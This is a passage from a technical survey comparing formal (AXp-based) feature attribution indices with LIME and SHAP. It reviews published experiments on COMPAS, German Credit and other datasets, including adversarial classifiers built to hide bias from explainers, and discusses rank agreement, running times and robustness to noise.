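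Biradar and colleagues ran this attack on two datasets. COMPAS covers 6,172 defendants in Broward County, Florida, whom risk-assessment software had labelled high or low risk. For this dataset, the biased model used only race, and the innocuous model used one or two synthetic columns unrelated to race. German Credit covers 1,000 loan applicants. Its sensitive feature was gender, and its innocuous feature was the loan rate as a percentage of income. The table shows how often the sensitive feature ranked first, and its COMPAS results are for two synthetic columns. Where runs were repeated, the table gives means and standard deviations over ten random versions of the data.

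| Attack | LIME or SHAP, whichever was attacked | Holler-Packel and Deegan-Packel | Responsibility index |
|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS, against LIME | 0% | 84.5% | 92.1% |
| repeated | 0% | 83 ± 1% | 91 ± 1% |
| COMPAS, against SHAP | 41.6% | 86.7% | 94.6% |
| repeated | 24 ± 6% | 84 ± 2% | 93 ± 1% |
| German Credit, against LIME | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| repeated | 0% | 53 ± 39% | 60 ± 33% |
| German Credit, against SHAP | 0% | about 87% | at least 87% |
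| repeated | about 2% | 18 ± 23% | 25 ± 28% |

The COMPAS result also held with a single synthetic column. SHAP did even worse there, ranking race first for only 19.9% of defendants, while the two AXp-based indices did so for 86.4%. The detectors' test accuracy was about 85%, and Biradar and colleagues report that race did not rank first when the detector had wrongly flagged a real defendant. The decision was not based on race in those cases, so a lower rank was correct.

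Holler-Packel and Deegan-Packel rank race first equally often in every COMPAS experiment and differ only below first place. In the first SHAP experiment, for example, one of the synthetic columns came second for 47% of defendants under Holler-Packel and 55% under Deegan-Packel.

The indices agree on the top feature because race belongs to every AXp for a defendant whom the detector accepts and would still accept with a different race on file. For such a defendant, changing race alone changes the class, so no set of features that leaves race free is sufficient. No other feature can then have a higher Holler-Packel count or Deegan-Packel sum. Shapley-Shubik and Banzhaf would also rank race first, at least jointly, because no other feature can guarantee the decision without it. The experiment is therefore good evidence for the sufficiency game over SHAP's game, but it could hardly have distinguished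 between the indices.

The responsibility index's higher figures do not show that it detects bias better, because features with equal scores share a rank. In the first SHAP experiment, each synthetic column also came first for more than 60% of defendants. Such ties are expected when the biased and innocuous models would give a defendant the same class. Fixing race and the two synthetic columns then guarantees that class whatever the detector outputs, so all three features tie for first place if no shorter AXp exists.

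The German Credit result largely disappeared when the experiment was repeated. In the attack on SHAP, gender ranked first for only 18% of applicants under the two AXp-based indices, and the standard deviation was larger than the mean. By the argument above, gender should rank first whenever the detector accepts an applicant and would still accept them if their recorded gender were changed. The low figure suggests that the detectors often did not meet this condition, so many of these classifiers may not have been hiding a reliance on gender as intended.

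Even the COMPAS result has two limitations. First, the attacks targeted LIME and SHAP, and nobody tried to fool a count of AXps. A developer who expected an auditor to count AXps might store race in two columns, since duplicating a feature splits its AXps between the copies. Second, the methods had unequal access to the model. LIME and SHAP need only its outputs, but listing AXps requires the model itself, and an auditor with the model could find the detector by inspecting it.

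### AxFi, Deegan-Packel and SHAP on ordinary models

Huang and colleagues compared four scores on models not built to deceive: the two versions of AxFi, the Deegan-Packel score over AXps, and SHAP. They computed each score for 50 test cases from each of ten datasets. The models were single decision trees, boosted trees (20 trees of depth 3 per class) and logistic regressions. For the two datasets with numerical predictions, they counted a set of features as sufficient if it kept the prediction within 1.5 of the original.

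To compare rankings, they used *rank-biased overlap*. It takes the share of features that two lists have in common in their top one, top two, top three and so on, and adds up these shares, giving each depth half the weight of the one before. They stopped at the top five, so the highest possible value is 0.97. For a single case, two lists score at least 0.5 if they have the same top feature and at most 0.47 if they don't.

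The table gives averages, with SHAP scores ranked by absolute size. "AxFi" in the last three columns is the Shapley version.

| Dataset | Model | AxFi: Shapley and Banzhaf | AxFi and Deegan-Packel | AxFi and SHAP | Deegan-Packel and SHAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | tree | 0.96 | 0.57 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| COMPAS | tree | 0.97 | 0.72 | 0.59 | 0.70 |
| Recidivism | tree | 0.97 | 0.75 | 0.56 | 0.48 |
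| Auto-MPG | regression tree | 0.97 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.52 |
| Boston House Prices | regression tree | 0.97 | 0.57 | 0.38 | 0.38 |
| Diabetes | boosted trees | 0.95 | 0.70 | 0.64 | 0.62 |
| Vehicle | boosted trees | 0.83 | 0.18 | 0.36 | 0.30 |
| Wine-Recognition | boosted trees | 0.97 | 0.08 | 0.11 | 0.06 |
| Openstack | logistic regression | 0.97 | 0.60 | 0.13 | 0.17 |
| Qt | logistic regression | 0.97 | 0.79 | 0.15 | 0.06 |

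The Shapley and Banzhaf versions of AxFi nearly always picked the same top features. On four of the datasets, the top five features matched in all 50 cases. The exception was Vehicle, where the overlap was 0.09 in the worst case.

AxFi and Deegan-Packel often disagreed, although both come from formal explanations of the same decision. On Wine-Recognition, their overlap was at most 0.28 in all 50 cases, so they never shared a top feature. This is consistent with the scorecard, where counting CXps instead of AXps reversed the order of B and C. But AxFi also weights each CXp by the altered inputs it covers, and the comparison does not isolate the effect of those weights.

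For one case in the Recidivism data, AxFi, Deegan-Packel and SHAP all put age, prison violations, prior convictions and crime against property in the top four, but in different orders. They also disagree about lower-ranked features. The number of months served has a SHAP score near zero but a clearly nonzero score under the other two methods. Deegan-Packel ranks it above being married, while the Banzhaf version of AxFi ranks it below.

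These results do not show which ranking is right. Low agreement with SHAP counts against SHAP only if one already believes that explanations should be about guarantees.

The average running times vary enormously. The published table gives no unit, but they are presumably seconds.

| Dataset | Model | Deegan-Packel | AxFi | SHAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | tree | 0.020 | 0.006 | 26.251 |
| COMPAS | tree | 0.013 | 0.004 | 4.875 |
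| Recidivism | tree | 0.039 | 0.009 | 25.979 |
| Auto-MPG | regression tree | 0.003 | 0.002 | 1.506 |
| Boston House Prices | regression tree | 0.004 | 0.002 | 17.383 |
| Diabetes | boosted trees | 0.846 | 0.969 | 0.001 |
| Vehicle | boosted trees | 432.669 | 492.592 | 0.001 |
| Wine-Recognition | boosted trees | 0.457 | 0.473 | 0.001 |
| Openstack | logistic regression | 0.049 | 0.262 | 0.017 |
| Qt | logistic regression | 0.053 | 0.324 | 0.022 |

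SHAP's long times on single trees are a poor measure of its speed, because Huang and colleagues used the general-purpose Kernel SHAP. The fast version for trees did not support the software that had trained these models. The boosted trees give a fairer comparison. If the times are in seconds, AxFi took more than eight minutes per case on Vehicle and SHAP took a thousandth of a second. Huang and colleagues attribute the Vehicle times to the large number of explanations and the difficulty of reasoning about many trees at once. Vehicle took about 500 times as long as Diabetes with the same type and depth of model, so an analyst cannot predict the running time from the type of model alone.

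AxFi beat Deegan-Packel on single trees. On logistic regression, where it relied on sampling, it took five to six times as long.

### Formal feature attribution against LIME and SHAP

Yu and colleagues made the first large comparison of this kind in 2023. They took formal feature attribution, the proportion of AXps that contain a feature, as the correct answer and measured how far LIME and SHAP departed from it. They compared the feature orders for boosted trees on 11 tabular datasets using Kendall's tau, which is 1 for identical orders, 0 for unrelated orders and −1 for reversed ones. The averages per dataset ranged from −0.36 to 0.22 for LIME and from −0.39 to 0.27 for SHAP, so neither method's order was strongly related to the AXp order.

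SHAP came closer on images. For handwritten digits shrunk to 100 pixels, its tau was 0.48 and 0.47 on the two tasks, against −0.15 and −0.33 for LIME. For chest X-rays of the same size, tau was 0.24 for SHAP and −0.02 for LIME. Listing AXps for ten seconds gave an order closer to the exact one than SHAP's, though only slightly closer on one digit task (0.49 against 0.48). On logistic regressions that predict which software changes will introduce bugs, exact attributions took less than a second per case, and tau was again close to zero for both methods.

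The design is circular if it is meant as a test of accuracy. Formal feature attribution matches itself perfectly by definition, and if SHAP were the reference instead, formal feature attribution would appear equally far off. Yu and colleagues partly acknowledge this by making their conclusion conditional on accepting their measure as correct.

One reason to hesitate comes from their own example, in which a model trained on COMPAS data predicts that an African American defendant with three prior offences will reoffend. Formal feature attribution and LIME both rank the "Asian" column, whose value is "no", as the most important feature, while SHAP gives it very little weight. The data have a separate yes/no column for each ethnic group. If these columns vary freely, the sufficiency test includes defendants recorded as both African American and Asian. Under a test that allowed only one "yes",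 fixing "African American" at "yes" would also fix "Asian" at "no". The top rank may therefore reflect the encoding more than the way the model treats real defendants.

Yu and colleagues found that the Deegan-Packel scores were almost identical to the Holler-Packel scores after normalisation, so they reported only the latter in the main text. This happens when a decision's AXps are all about the same size, because dividing by size then rescales every score by about the same factor. Together with the matching first places on COMPAS, the similar scores suggest that the choice between these two indices has mattered little on the models tested so far.

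The 2025 experiments by Huang and colleagues support the finding that AXp-based scores and SHAP diverge, including on the same two software datasets. The divergence is common but not universal, as the overlap was higher on their COMPAS tree.

### Shapley and Banzhaf on trees

Karczmarz, Mukherjee and colleagues compared the Shapley and Banzhaf indices within SHAP's game on tree models. Their work is the usual evidence that the choice between the two makes little difference there. Zhu, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) cite it in *Interval-valued SHAP in Tree-Based Models* for the observation that Banzhaf values often rank features much as Shapley values do.

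The structure of trees makes close agreement between Shapley and Banzhaf likely. In SHAP's game, each leaf's contribution depends only on the features along its path, so for trees of depth 3 the value function is a sum of effects of single features, pairs and triples. Both indices give a feature all of its single effect and half of each pair effect. They differ only on triples, where Shapley gives each feature a third of the effect and Banzhaf gives it a quarter. Large disagreements require deep trees with strong effects that involve many features at once.

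The same fractions explain most of the agreement between the two versions of AxFi. In a CXp with two members, each feature's share is one half under both indices. With three members, it is a third under Shapley and a quarter under Banzhaf. But CXps can be large even when the trees are shallow, because changing a decision may require changes in many trees. In a CXp with ten members, each gets 1/10 under Shapley and 1/512 under Banzhaf. Large CXps would account for the disagreement on Vehicle, but the published overlaps do not include CXp sizes.

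None of these results concerns the sufficiency game. In that game, Shapley-Shubik and Banzhaf must rank features identically on any logistic regression, so testing whether they differ in practice would require models that can reach the same decision in alternative ways.

### Whether Banzhaf rankings withstand noise better

Advocates of the Banzhaf value often say that its rankings are more robust to noise. Wang and Jia argued this in 2023 for valuing training data, where the players are training examples, not features. The value of a set of examples is the performance of a model trained on them.

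In *Efficient Banzhaf-Based Data Valuation for k-Nearest Neighbors Classification*, Zhang, Oettershagen and colleagues (2026) used a classifier that gives a new point the majority class of its five nearest training points. They added training points with random labels in a distant corner of a small two-dimensional dataset. The added points had Banzhaf values of zero. The original points' Banzhaf values did not change, but their total Shapley value fell by more than 25%.

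A training point can affect the result only if it is among the five nearest points present, so the most distant of 100 training points can matter only when at most four others are present. Sets that small have 5% of the Shapley weight but about 6 × 10⁻²⁴ of the Banzhaf weight, so the Banzhaf values of distant points are practically, but not exactly, zero.

This advantage does not extend to irrelevant features, because adding a null player to the sufficiency game leaves every other feature's score unchanged under all four indices. Trained models sometimes use meaningless features, but those features are then relevant to the model's decisions, and a faithful score should reflect that.

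Duplicating condition D on the scorecard cut each column's score by at least half under both indices, although Zhang and colleagues suggest that Banzhaf can be less sensitive to duplicate training points.

Noise can also enter through the value function, for instance when an analyst estimates expected outputs by sampling. Suppose a model has 21 features, and the estimate for every set has an independent error with a standard deviation of 0.1. Even if the analyst evaluated all the sets, the resulting scores would have these errors:

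| The lender requires | Banzhaf score | Standard error | Shapley score | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| any 11 of 21 conditions | 0.176 | 0.00014 | 0.048 | 0.0098 |
| all 21 conditions | 0.00000095 | 0.00014 | 0.048 | 0.0098 |

Banzhaf's errors are about 70 times smaller than Shapley's because it spreads its weight over two million sets, while Shapley puts much of its weight on a few. The smaller errors are an advantage for the first lender. For the second, the error is about 145 times as large as the Banzhaf score, so that score can't be distinguished from noise, while the Shapley score still clearly can. Banzhaf suppresses the effects of very small and very large sets, whether those effects are noise or the whole reason for the decision.

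The errors in Shapley scores are also easier to reduce than they look in the table. About 95% of the variance in a feature's score comes from four sets: the empty set, the feature alone, all the other features, and all the features together. Measuring those four precisely would cut the standard error from 0.0098 to 0.0023. In the sufficiency game, there is no such error if a solver determines exactly whether each set is sufficient.

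A third kind of noise is in the training data. Zhu and colleagues measured how far SHAP scores could move if a few extra cases with unknown labels landed in a tree's leaves while its structure stayed the same. For one patient whom their tree classified as non-diabetic, glucose had an absolute score of 0.137 and body mass index 0.130. Two extra cases could move these scores anywhere within 0.133–0.141 and 0.122–0.135, respectively. Because these ranges overlap, the method cannot certify which feature comes first, but both stay well ahead of age in third place. For a second patient, glucose led by a wide margin whatever the extra cases were.

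Zhu and colleagues checked the ranges against the variation in scores when they retrained models on resampled data. Features with wider ranges tended to vary more across retrained models, with average rank correlations of 0.80 to 0.92 for random forests and 0.36 to 0.57 for single trees. In the forests, scores were more fragile when the prediction was close. They show that the same formulas work for Banzhaf values, but their experiments use only Shapley values, so the results cannot show whether Banzhaf rankings would have been steadier.

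### A test that could separate the indices

Biradar and colleagues left an empirical comparison of their three AXp-based scores to future work. Two years later, Naudot and colleagues still described how to choose a power index for an explanation task as understudied. None of the experiments described here scored the same decisions with all four indices (Shapley-Shubik, Banzhaf, Deegan-Packel and Holler-Packel), and none asked people to use the scores.

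Comparing all four indices on a standard dataset might not be very informative. If one feature is necessary for every decision, as race nearly was in the COMPAS attack, all four rank it first. If the AXps have similar sizes, Deegan-Packel and Holler-Packel give nearly the same scores. A more informative test would need decisions with both short and long AXps and several routes to the same outcome. It would also need a task on which users' performance can vary, such as predicting which missing document would leave an approval in doubt.
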